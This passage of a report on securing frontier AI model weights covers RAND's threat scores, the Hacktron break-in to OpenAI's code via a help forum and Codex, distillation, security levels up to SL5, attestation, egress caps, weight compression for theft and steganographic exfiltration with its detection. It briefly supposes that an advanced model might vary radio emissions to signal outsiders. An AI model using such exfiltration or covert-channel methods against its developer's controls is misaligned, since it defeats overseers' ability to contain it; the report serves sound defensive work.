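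RAND also estimated how feasible each vector is for each class. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. Getting an agent hired by the developer scores 1 for a crime syndicate, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. The agent has to be good enough to get a job at a frontier AI company and willing to work there for months or years before stealing anything. A state can recruit a suitable graduate and wait, but few criminal gangs can. Bribing someone who already works there is more feasible for a syndicate, with a score of 4.

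Other routes are open to almost any attacker. Social engineering (deceiving staff into helping) scores 3 even for amateurs and 5 for a syndicate. Of the 38 vectors, 13 score at least 4 for a syndicate or insider, and 20 score 5 for a top-priority state operation.

These scores assume a target with only basic security, and they count an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. They are also for one attempt. If ten groups each have a 20 per cent chance and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

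1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent

The results would not be fully independent in practice, since a defence that stops one group may stop the others. But a low score still gives little protection to a target that many groups attack. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about states and the upper security levels.

### The Hacktron break-in

On 25 July, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron combined several routes of attack to get into OpenAI's internal code, starting from its public help forum. They describe the attack in *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026). The forum ran on Discourse, which used an open-source library, libheif, to open certain image files. Hacktron exploited a flaw in libheif to run its own code on the forum's server. The library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before, but the version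 on the forum lacked the fix.

Visitors could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. Once Hacktron controlled the forum, a flaw in OpenAI's sign-in system let it take over the ChatGPT accounts of employees who had used the forum. These accounts also gave access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which at least one employee had connected to the company's private code. Hacktron used Codex to submit a harmless pull request (a proposed code change) to prove it had access.

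The researchers reached OpenAI's code less than 72 hours after their first discovery, although they had been studying frontier AI companies for some months. Anthropic's Claude helped by finding the missing fixes in the image library. *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty* (Waqas, 2026) focuses on that help. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after Hacktron's report. In November it announced that Hacktron would test the security of its connections to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

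A small team with modest resources therefore reached a frontier developer's code through a help forum, a route few people would have ranked near the top. The most obvious danger was to OpenAI's know-how, since code contains a good deal of it. The code's integrity was also at some risk, because an attacker who can propose changes may get a malicious one past the reviewers.

Hacktron did not show that it could reach the weights. It stopped testing that afternoon and avoided learning anything sensitive, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much further an attacker could have gone with those accounts. Harjas is probably right that a state could have done far more, but the break-in is evidence only of what a small team could do with a weakness that OpenAI has since fixed.

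### Distillation

Some attackers use distillation, which doesn't require breaking in. In their September warning about it, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The companies spread their requests over different accounts and platforms, CyberScoop reported. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

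Companies often use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Just Security explains that the campaigns disclosed in February 2026 were different because they relied on fraudulent accounts and deliberately got around the developers' defences. In April, the White House made a similar accusation, which the Chinese embassy called "pure slander", as PC Gamer reported.

The September advisory is good evidence that American agencies see distillation as a major way capability leaves the country. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that they called it the "critical core" of the six companies' strategy for developing models. But token counts do not show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from American ones. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*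 (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. A model that looks equal on some tests can still be weaker in other areas.

Expecting weight security to prevent this is another common mistake. Suppose a company collects ten billion tokens of output. At about four bytes of text per token, that is

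10,000,000,000 × 4 bytes = 40 gigabytes

which is 2 per cent of the size of the 2-terabyte model. Even a tight limit on outgoing data has to let customers' answers through, because the developer is selling them. The weights could sit in a perfectly secure vault while the distillation went on.

Developers need other defences against distillation, such as checking who their customers are, limiting how much each one can extract and looking for groups of accounts that behave like a single customer. Ordinary security helps a little because, as RAND notes, an attacker with a stolen employee login might be able to reset a customer's usage limits and so make distillation easier. In 2024 RAND's experts gave distillation a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success in a standard state operation, but warned that this could change very quickly. Developers should not rely on that estimate after two years of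 campaigns on this scale.

Weight security is still useful even though it doesn't stop distillation. A company that distils a model still has to train its own, which requires chips and skill, and it doesn't get an exact copy. A criminal group that could run stolen weights would struggle to train a comparable model from the original model's outputs.

### Ranking the threats

A simple way to rank threats is to multiply the chance that each will succeed in a given year by the harm it would do. The table does this for four threats and two people, one who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe and one who fears it. All the numbers are invented, and the harm is in billions of dollars.

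| Threat | Chance in a year | Harm, to the doubter | Expected harm, to the doubter | Harm, to the worrier | Expected harm, to the worrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival distils the model | 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Criminals copy the weights using a stolen login | 4% | 10 | 0.4 | 30 | 1.2 |
| A state gets an agent hired, who copies the weights | 1% | 20 | 0.2 | 500 | 5 |
| An intruder tampers with the model | 0.5% | 20 | 0.1 | 400 | 2 |

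The two agree on every probability but have different priorities. The doubter is most concerned about distillation, while the worrier puts the state's agent first and tampering second.

The doubter and the worrier may agree more about what to buy, because one measure can reduce several threats. Suppose strict limits on what any single account can do would halve the last three threats. The doubter would value those limits at $350 million a year and the worrier at $4.1 billion. Controls that halved distillation would be worth $450 million to the doubter and $900 million to the worrier. If each measure cost $100 million a year, they would both buy the two measures. At $400 million each, the doubter would buy only the distillation controls, and the worrier would still buy both.

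The probabilities are harder to estimate than the table suggests. A developer can count the phishing emails it receives but not the foreign agents on its staff, and RAND warns that counting only detected attacks would underestimate the threat from states. Experts' views also vary with their professional background. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection was worth its cost, while most of those with an intelligence background thought it essential against states. A developer that consults only one of these groups will get a lopsided ranking.

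The ranking also goes out of date. A new model may be much more useful to a criminal than the last one, or capable enough at AI research to attract a state that had shown little interest. Connecting a coding agent to the company's private code gives attackers a new route. A developer that reviews its threat model once a year could release two or three frontier models between reviews, so it makes more sense to review it before each new model and whenever staff or agents gain a new kind of access.

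## Choosing a security level and the controls it needs

Once a developer has ranked the threats to a model, it can choose a security level, because RAND defined its levels by the attackers they stop. The choice commits the developer to a long list of controls. It can put some in place this month, but it has to start on those that involve new buildings or chips years before it needs them.

### Matching the level to the model

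The developer first works out who would gain most from a copy of the model and how hard they would try to get one. A model that is mainly useful for fraud and routine hacking will attract criminals, so it needs SL3. One that can find serious flaws in widely used software is worth a standard intelligence operation to many states, so it needs SL4. If a model can do AI research by itself, a leading state may make stealing it one of its few top priorities, and only SL5 is meant to stop such an effort. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) also had in mind a developer approaching fully automated AI research when they drafted requirements for SL5, the highest level, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

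The developer makes this judgement itself unless the law or its own commitments decide it. Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation set the capability threshold above which a model needs SL5, so a developer can set it high to avoid the expense. As a safeguard, RAND suggests protecting a possibly dangerous model by default until somebody has assessed it.

People who disagree about AI will choose different security levels, but each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. Someone who worries only about criminals will stop at SL3, while someone who expects a state to steal an automated AI researcher will go on to SL5. Both want the controls up to SL3 and disagree only about those added at SL4 and SL5.

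A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the security level has to cover every copy, including researchers' copies. It also has to suit the models the developer will have when the security work is finished, and the newest of those may need a higher level than today's newest model.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

RAND describes a benchmark system for each level. These are experts' estimates of the minimum, not a standard that a company can pass.

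| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights may be | Any suitably protected server | A few centrally managed locations | Machines physically separate from everything else | An isolated network or sealed devices |
| Software and suppliers | The security team reviews new suppliers | Suppliers with access match the developer's own security | Only approved programs run, and auditors check the code in the hardware | The developer writes the software or gets it from an extremely reliable source |
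| Security team | Someone qualified on call at all hours | At least 24 people, or 5 per cent of staff if that is more | About 100 people | At least as many, with a dedicated group looking for unknown flaws |
| Independent layers of defence | No set number | 2 | 4 | 8 |

SL2 mostly means applying good ordinary practice everywhere. The developer encrypts the weights, keeps them off laptops and records every sensitive interaction in a log that nobody can edit. Staff log in with physical security keys, and an outside firm tries to break in before the developer calls the system secure. Production systems get security updates within 21 days. Even SL2 is demanding if it has to cover everything an attacker can reach. The forum through which Hacktron reached OpenAI, for example, lacked a fix that had been available for about a year.

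At SL2, researchers can copy the weights to another server if the same protections apply there, but at SL3 they cannot make their own copies. RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 run their own code on them through a channel that restricts the output. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any copy, such as one for a new data centre. At least two people must approve each change to sensitive code, and the system must not have an override that lets one person skip this.

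Some of the experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Better interfaces make this disagreement less important, because most people who work with a model don't need to read the weight file. The customer service can accept and return text. For fine-tuning, RAND describes two functions that a researcher could call. One runs inputs through the model and returns the results. The other passes the errors the researcher has measured back through the model to calculate how to adjust the weights.

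These interfaces also have to be hard to misuse. A function that returns one weight at a time might look harmless. But at a million calls a second, it would give away all the weights of the trillion-weight example model in

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 12 days

Many existing tools for debugging models or studying their internals need full access to the weights. Researchers who use these tools would have to work in a room with an isolated network and could not take phones or storage devices in or out.

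SL3 is the first level that covers dishonest employees. The developer checks everyone's background, screens people with access to the weights every six months, and trains staff to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed something concerning before the arrest. That supports the training, although the figure leaves out thieves who were never caught and doesn't show how many honest employees behaved in similar ways.

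### Keeping out states

A state may know of dozens of software flaws that nobody else has found. RAND's SL4 controls therefore do not rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. Every connection to the machines holding the weights goes through a simple device that cannot run arbitrary programs, and hardware also limits how much data can leave. Monitoring records travel over a one-way link to a separate network, where an intruder cannot erase them. Engineers must wait at least 24 hours before changing the code around the weights, so an intruder who has taken over several employees' accounts cannot propose and approve a change overnight.

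RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass the strict supply-chain review required at this level, because each depends on so much other software. A developer would have to put great effort into securing one or build its own. The developer also has to give its security team a veto over product decisions and vet its investors, who might otherwise press it to relax its security.

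At SL5, armed guards protect the machines and nobody works on them alone. Staff inspect the equipment frequently, perhaps weekly, for drill holes and replaced cables. If someone loses a key to an encrypted copy of the weights, that copy cannot be recovered. When the service fails, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to repair it, even if customers are waiting.

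Training and most research can take place on an isolated network, but serving customers from one is harder. RAND proposes sealed devices that hold the weights and answer requests but cannot output the weights. Organisations already use similar devices, called hardware security modules, to protect the small secret keys that help browsers identify genuine websites. A frontier model is far larger than these keys and has to run across many chips that exchange data quickly. In 2024, RAND knew of no working version for a frontier model.

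The independent layers in the table are defences that should each hold even if all the others have failed. Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through any one of them. The chances of getting through two, four and eight layers are

0.3² = 9 per cent

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8 per cent

0.3⁸ ≈ 0.007 per cent

In practice, security layers tend to share weaknesses, such as an administrator's account that can change all of them. If an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of finding such a weakness, the total risk is about 1.8 per cent with four layers and 1.0 per cent with eight. A developer with four layers should deal with the account before it pays for four more.

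### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing protects the readable copy of the weights that exists while a model is running. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor whose memory can't be read by the rest of the machine or its administrators. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next major step.

Before the developer sends weights to a chip, it needs evidence that the chip is genuine and has the right software. Attestation is a signed proof of both. With a chip designed for the purpose, the whole process has six steps.

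1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, different for each one.
2. When the chip starts up, it accepts only firmware (its built-in software) that carries the manufacturer's signature. It computes a fingerprint of what it loads, a short number that changes if the software changes.
3. The developer's server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number and the fingerprint with its secret key. Because the number is new each time, an attacker cannot reuse an old reply.
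4. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones. If either check fails, the server sends nothing.
5. If both checks succeed, the server sends the weights, encrypted so that only this chip's TEE can decrypt them.
6. The chip blocks the host computer from the memory it is about to use, decrypts the weights and runs approved code on them. It encrypts the results before it lets the host back in.

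A large model needs many chips, so they have to check one another in a similar way and encrypt everything they exchange.

An intruder who takes over the host computer now finds only encrypted data, but attackers have other ways to reach the weights. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a TEE in the host's main processor to isolate memory and check code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Commercial makers of AI chips don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. A state that gets someone into the data centre could therefore attack a chip while it holds unencrypted weights. Anyone who can alter the chip during manufacturing can add a back door that bypasses all six steps.

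Attestation also shows only which code is running, and approved code can have flaws. A compromised host might request a series of permitted operations that together copy out the weights, although no single one would. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, counters this by having the chip check that operations arrive in an approved order. Another approach is to merge many small operations into a larger one and verify that it cannot leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either method will work for training and research, which use a much wider range of code than answering customers.

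Employees who approve the code can also defeat the protection, so approving it should also require two people. None of these controls stops distillation.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote the standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group as a collaboration of AI companies, chip providers, data centre operators and national security leaders. The group wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The contributors it thanks include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though being listed doesn't mean they endorse the result.

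The first version, from March 2026, has 43 controls in 10 families. Thiergart and colleagues took nearly all of them from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and added guidance for AI. Eleven concern systems and communications, and nine concern the supply chain. The other families cover access, configuration, device authentication, buildings, programme management, staff, purchasing and the integrity of systems and data.

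Under the standard, a developer trains and internally uses its most dangerous models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. This may rule out spreading a training run over several sites. Only code that the developer has tested and signed can run in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. Research moves faster on the rest of the network, where AI models can run experiments in confined environments without that full review.

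The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. They have interlocking doors, almost no windows and no wireless devices. Computers give off radio signals that can reveal the data they are processing, so the enclaves' equipment sits in racks that weaken those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might deliberately vary these signals to communicate with someone outside.

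Parts of the standard depend on unsolved problems. Unlike RAND's 2024 report, it covers tampering, and it requires the developer to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for content meant to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues say the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's agents, even with interviews and a screening every 13 months for people in the most sensitive jobs. They think the company may need government help.

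The standard suits a model that the developer keeps for its own use. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most capable models to provide more of their value through research inside the company than through sales. A developer that also wanted to sell access to such a model over the internet would still need something like RAND's sealed devices.

### What takes weeks and what takes years

The 43 controls are only part of what SL5 requires. Thiergart and colleagues chose them because a developer has to plan them years ahead. Chip designers must include security features before they send a design to the factory, so a customer who asks later has to wait for the next generation of chips. Radio shielding has to go into a building's walls, floor and ceiling during construction. Recruiting and vetting the staff who will run the building takes time, and rushing the vetting makes it easier for a state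 to get an agent hired.

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Time to put in place | Controls |
|---|---|
| Weeks | Deleting stray copies of the weights, removing access that people don't need, issuing physical security keys, requiring a second approval |
| Months | Moving researchers to restricted interfaces, setting up an insider programme, bringing suppliers up to standard |
| Years | Shielded buildings, chips that isolate their own memory, a large vetted workforce, sealed devices for serving customers |

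RAND generally advises developers to finish one security level before spending money on the next. But it advises a developer that has to move up several levels in a few years to begin the slow measures for the higher levels while it is still working on the lower ones.

Nobody knows when the first model that needs SL5 will appear. The next table shows how long that model would go without SL5 protection if preparation takes three years, depending on when the model arrives and when the developer starts preparing.

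| Preparation starts | Model arrives in 2 years | Model arrives in 4 years | Model arrives in 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 year | 0 | 0 |
| In 2 years | 3 years | 1 year | 0 |
| When the model arrives | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |

A developer that waits two years to see how fast AI is advancing leaves the model exposed for longer in both of the faster cases. Starting now is wasteful if the model takes eight years, because the buildings would be ready five years early and their chips would be out of date by the time they were needed. Someone who wants to race and expects automated AI research within two years therefore has the most reason to start now. Someone who wants a pause has a similar reason, since the protection should be ready before the pause begins. Someone who thinks no such model is coming has little reason to pay for a shielded building.

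The Task Force's six-month target makes an early start easier to accept, because a developer can prepare for SL5 without yet working under its restrictions. The restrictions that slow researchers most, such as the isolated network and the ban on writing code near the weights, don't apply until the developer activates them. But if the developer waits until a dangerous model exists, that model could be exposed for six months, so the developer has to act earlier, based on a forecast.

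Attackers will improve in the meantime. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national effort to reach that level, Nevo expects AI to make less well-resourced attackers increasingly capable. A system that meets SL3 now may not stop a crime syndicate in two years if the developer leaves it unchanged.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating but relies on the FT report, which Reuters said it could not verify. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official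 who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Anthropic disputed the account of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to such an exact rating. An outsider cannot see how many employees are allowed to copy the weights or whether two people actually approve each change, so the true level could be higher or lower.

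Anthropic's own risk report from August is better evidence. According to Faisal, the company said that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It put sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days, "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met that standard, though it was investing heavily to get there. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so excluding sophisticated ones might be enough to leave a company short of that level.

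Claude Opus 4 dates from 2025, and both companies now have much stronger models. Many intelligence agencies would be interested in Claude Mythos's hacking ability, so by the reasoning at the start of this section, the model needed SL4 when it appeared.

Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict employees' access to sensitive information, all of which could slow their research. The companies have started hiring the staff they would need. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has been recruiting from the CIA. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for at least ten people with direct experience of state-level hacking, whom a company can hire much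 faster than it can rebuild its data centres.

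## Limiting what can leave over the network

An intruder who has reached the weights still has to send terabytes of data out over the network. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposes an egress limit, which is a cap on the total amount of data a developer's servers can send. With this cap in place, even an attacker with complete control of those servers cannot send the weights out faster than the cap allows.

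The cap must be somewhere the attacker cannot change it. Thiergart and colleagues want it in hardware on the boundary of the enclave that holds the weights, so that it works even if nobody notices the theft. Simpler versions are already in use. Anthropic listed "egress bandwidth controls" among the measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to protect weights from non-state attackers. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that they were meant to help detect a theft as well as prevent one.

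### How long a theft would take

The time an attacker needs follows from a short formula:

time = file size ÷ (compression factor × outgoing rate)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the attacker can make the file before sending it, so a factor of 1 means no compression. A fast data-centre connection carries 10 gigabits, or 1.25 gigabytes, a second. At that rate the uncompressed 2-terabyte model takes

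2,000 gigabytes ÷ 1.25 gigabytes a second = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes

At 1 megabyte a second it takes

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte a second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days

Few security teams could find and stop an intruder in 27 minutes, but 23 days gives them a reasonable chance.

The developer cannot set the cap below what its customers need. A typical model picks each token from a list of about 100,000, and 17 bits are enough to say which one it picked. (Ordinary text takes about 32 bits per token, so it saves space to send the token's number and turn it into text outside the cap.) A service that emits one billion tokens a day therefore sends

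1,000,000,000 × 17 bits ≈ 2.1 gigabytes a day

At that rate, the weights would take about 940 days to leave. A service that outputs one trillion tokens a day sends 2.1 terabytes daily, so the same weights could leave in under a day.

*Text compression can help secure model weights*, a 2026 post by one of the researchers working on this problem, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size, so a cap on outgoing data alone would delay theft of the weights by about a day. A reader commented that OpenAI's API handled 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, and guessed that a tenth of such traffic is output. These estimates are rough and traffic has grown since, but Greenblatt also thought it likely that a developer's normal output was on the same scale as its weights.

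A thief who used all the outgoing traffic the cap allows would be noticed, because every customer's request would fail. But the cap has to leave room for busy hours. If it is twice the average traffic, about half of it goes unused, and a thief could use that half without delaying anyone. The developer therefore also has to watch for unexplained traffic below the cap. It should also add up the caps on all its sites, since an attacker inside ten data centres could take a tenth of the weights from each.

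A model used only for the developer's own research is much easier to protect this way. Thiergart and colleagues suggest doing most of the work inside the enclave and sending out only the results, without the long reasoning the model writes before it answers. They don't specify the size of the cap, because it depends on the model and the attacker.

### Smaller weights

Attackers often compress data before sending it, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tests how far they could compress model weights. A thief can compress a model more than a company that needs it to run well immediately, because the thief can accept a badly damaged model and repair it later with some extra training.

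In the main experiment, the researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They then repaired it by training it on one billion tokens, compared with seven trillion in the original training. The repaired model scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, so the ability came from the compressed weights. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 ÷ 1.15 is nearer 14.

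The evidence for larger models is weaker. Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5 per cent to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits per weight, and even at 3 bits it reached only 65.5. Its repair was much shorter, at 50 million tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether size or lack of training caused the drop. The paper also suggests that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold, but that figure comes from comparing the weights before and after compression. The researchers did not test how well the compressed model worked.

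Sixteen-fold is therefore a sensible allowance for a defender, but it is neither proven for frontier models nor an upper limit. It greatly affects the times.

| Outgoing rate | Uncompressed | Compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 35 hours |
| One billion tokens a day | 940 days | 59 days |
| One trillion tokens a day | 23 hours | 1.4 hours |

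The compression factor applies to a file with 16 bits per weight. If a developer already stores its model at 4 bits per weight, the file is a quarter of that size, and a thief could shrink it only about fourfold to reach the same final size.

The same paper estimates a thief's chance of success when the developer inspects outgoing traffic. The thief then has to hide the data in ordinary answers to accounts they control, a technique called steganography. The time in days is

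T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives in a day, N is the number of accounts and s is the share of each answer that can hide data. If the defender has a chance p of noticing on any day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is

(1 − p)ᵀ

The researchers assume 1.8 trillion model weights, 200,000 accounts, 32-fold compression and a 0.1 per cent daily chance of detection. They also assume that a tenth of each answer can be used to hide data. The table shows the results.

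| What customers receive | Time, uncompressed | Time, compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

For text alone, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from 0.2 per cent to 83 per cent. That result depends heavily on the assumed chance of detection, which seems too low for someone running 200,000 false accounts for six months. If the chance of detection is 1 per cent a day, the 83 per cent falls to 15 per cent. The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out the extra risk of detection when a thief sends more data.

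The rows for images, voice and video are more useful to a defender because they show how much security a developer loses by letting these outputs leave from the machines that hold its language model. The paper suggests that the language model instead send text over a slow link to separate machines, which would generate the images, voice and video and send them to customers. Those machines would hold weights of their own, but probably less valuable ones.

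### How tight the cap has to be

A developer can also use the formula to calculate how much output it can allow if the secret must last a given time. Compressed 16-fold, the example model is one trillion bits, the same amount of data as 59 billion tokens. To keep the full model from leaking for six months, which is how long a model stayed at the frontier in the earlier race example, the developer could allow about 320 million tokens of output a day. The limit falls to 160 million for the 12-month cycle under pacing and 80 million for a two-year pause.

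All of these are far below a trillion. At any pace, a cap alone can protect a model that a few research teams use, but not one on sale to the public. A long pause also requires a cap four times as tight as a race does, which could be a problem if the developer wants to keep selling its existing models during the pause.

### Smaller answers

The developer can tighten the cap on outgoing data without turning customers away if it compresses their answers, because text compresses more easily than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways to compress the text.

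The simplest to use gives the customer exactly the same text. A small model runs on both sides of the cap and predicts each token from the ones before it. The inner machine then sends only the information needed to correct or confirm the prediction. A token to which the small model gave a probability p costs about

log₂(1 ÷ p) bits

so a token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand costs about 10. On real conversations with chatbots, an ordinary small model reduced the text to 18 per cent of its size at 17 bits per token. Versions specialised by topic reduced it to 9 per cent, or 10 per cent when the system had to guess the topic from the customer's request.

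If the trillion-token service compressed its answers tenfold, it could lower its cap by the same factor. Stealing the uncompressed weights would then take about nine days instead of one, and stealing weights compressed 16-fold would take 14 hours. That is an improvement, but still not much time to respond to an attack that starts over a weekend.

Asking the model to shorten its answers before compressing them reduced competition mathematics answers to between 3 and 4 per cent of their original size. The customer then gets the shortened version, which may leave out something they needed.

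The most extreme method works like the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the cap drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it for a stronger model to answer. Only the ten bits of answers have to cross the boundary, because the stronger model can reproduce the questions itself. Of the problems that the small model had got wrong and a stronger one had got right, this method corrected 23 to 72 per cent on the easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones.

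Much of that gain came from checking the work again. On a test of school mathematics, the small model corrected 23 per cent of its failures with the stronger model's help and 19 per cent when it answered its own questions. The stronger model also had the correct solutions, which it would not have in normal use. Rinberg and colleagues imagine a layered system in which the most capable model sends a few bits to a weaker one that responds to customers. These results suggest that the weaker model would still fail on many of the problems that people would pay to use the stronger one for.

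Even the exact method is fragile because both copies of the small model must make identical predictions, and a tiny rounding difference can garble the rest of an answer.

### Checking that the answers are genuine

A cap on outgoing data limits how fast a thief can steal weights but does not show whether a particular answer contains stolen data. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes having another model look for improbable text, such as long strings of apparently random words. A careful thief can evade this filter by hiding the data in choices between plausible words.

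*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check on whether the model really produced that answer, which is harder to fake. Models choose their tokens partly at random, but the random choices come from a starting number called a seed. With the same request, settings and seed, the same model should produce the same answer again.

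1. A trusted machine logs every request and answer, with its seed and settings.
2. A separate server picks some of these at random, in a way the attacker cannot predict.
3. It runs the trusted model over each request and answer, and works out which token the model should have chosen at every position.
4. It compares those tokens with the ones the customer received and scores any differences.

The third step takes less computing time than generating the answer did, because the server already has the whole text and can process every position at once instead of producing one token after another.

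Answers sometimes also differ when no one has tampered with them. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes the token the model chooses. When Rinberg and colleagues asked a hosted OpenAI model the same question 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers differed at about 5 per cent of the recorded positions. The checker therefore calculates the probability that rounding explains a mismatch. If rounding is an unlikely explanation, the checker classes the token as suspicious if the model ranked it among its top few choices, and as dangerous if the model ranked it lower.

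The checker limits how much data a thief can hide in the model's output. A thief can't hide anything at a position where the checker would accept only one token, but can hide one bit where it would accept two. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model tested, the hidden capacity was less than 0.5 per cent of what the tokens could otherwise carry, or at most one bit in every twelve tokens. To stay unnoticed, a thief would have to send data more than 200 times more slowly. The tests also covered Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and a small Qwen model, and each model answered 500 requests with up to 500 tokens per answer.

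The paper estimates that for a 1-terabyte model and a terabyte of traffic a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one, assuming the thief cannot compress the weights. In the trillion-token example, verification lengthens the theft from under a day to about 190 days without compression, and from 1.4 hours to about 12 days with 16-fold compression. Twelve days is still a great improvement, but well short of the six months that even a racer would want.

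The paper is inconsistent about the false-alarm rate, giving it as below 1 per cent in the abstract and 0.01 per cent in the introduction. If a service checked 1 per cent of a trillion tokens a day, or 10 billion tokens, the first rate would produce up to 100 million false alarms a day and the second 1 million. Either would be too many to investigate one by one, so the developer would have to look for accounts or machines with far more mismatches than usual. Rinberg and colleagues leave it to the security team to decide how.

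Random checking does at least catch a busy thief quickly. If 1 per cent of messages contain hidden data, the chance that a sample of 460 includes at least one is

1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 99 per cent

One such message would prove little because of the false alarms. Collecting 100 of them with the same confidence takes about 12,500 checks, which is still few for a service that answers millions of requests. The developer can then slow down the accounts involved or isolate the machine that produced the answers. Checking also reveals ordinary faults in the service, so a developer has a reason to do it even if nobody is trying to steal anything.

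The protection depends on the intruder not controlling the log, the seeds, the choice of samples or the checking server. It also needs a cap on outgoing data, because otherwise a thief who didn't mind being caught could send out the whole model before anyone read the alert. Nobody has shown that it works as well on a frontier model, which may be dozens of times larger than the models tested and may use faster methods of generating text that need a modified check.

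### Changing the weights

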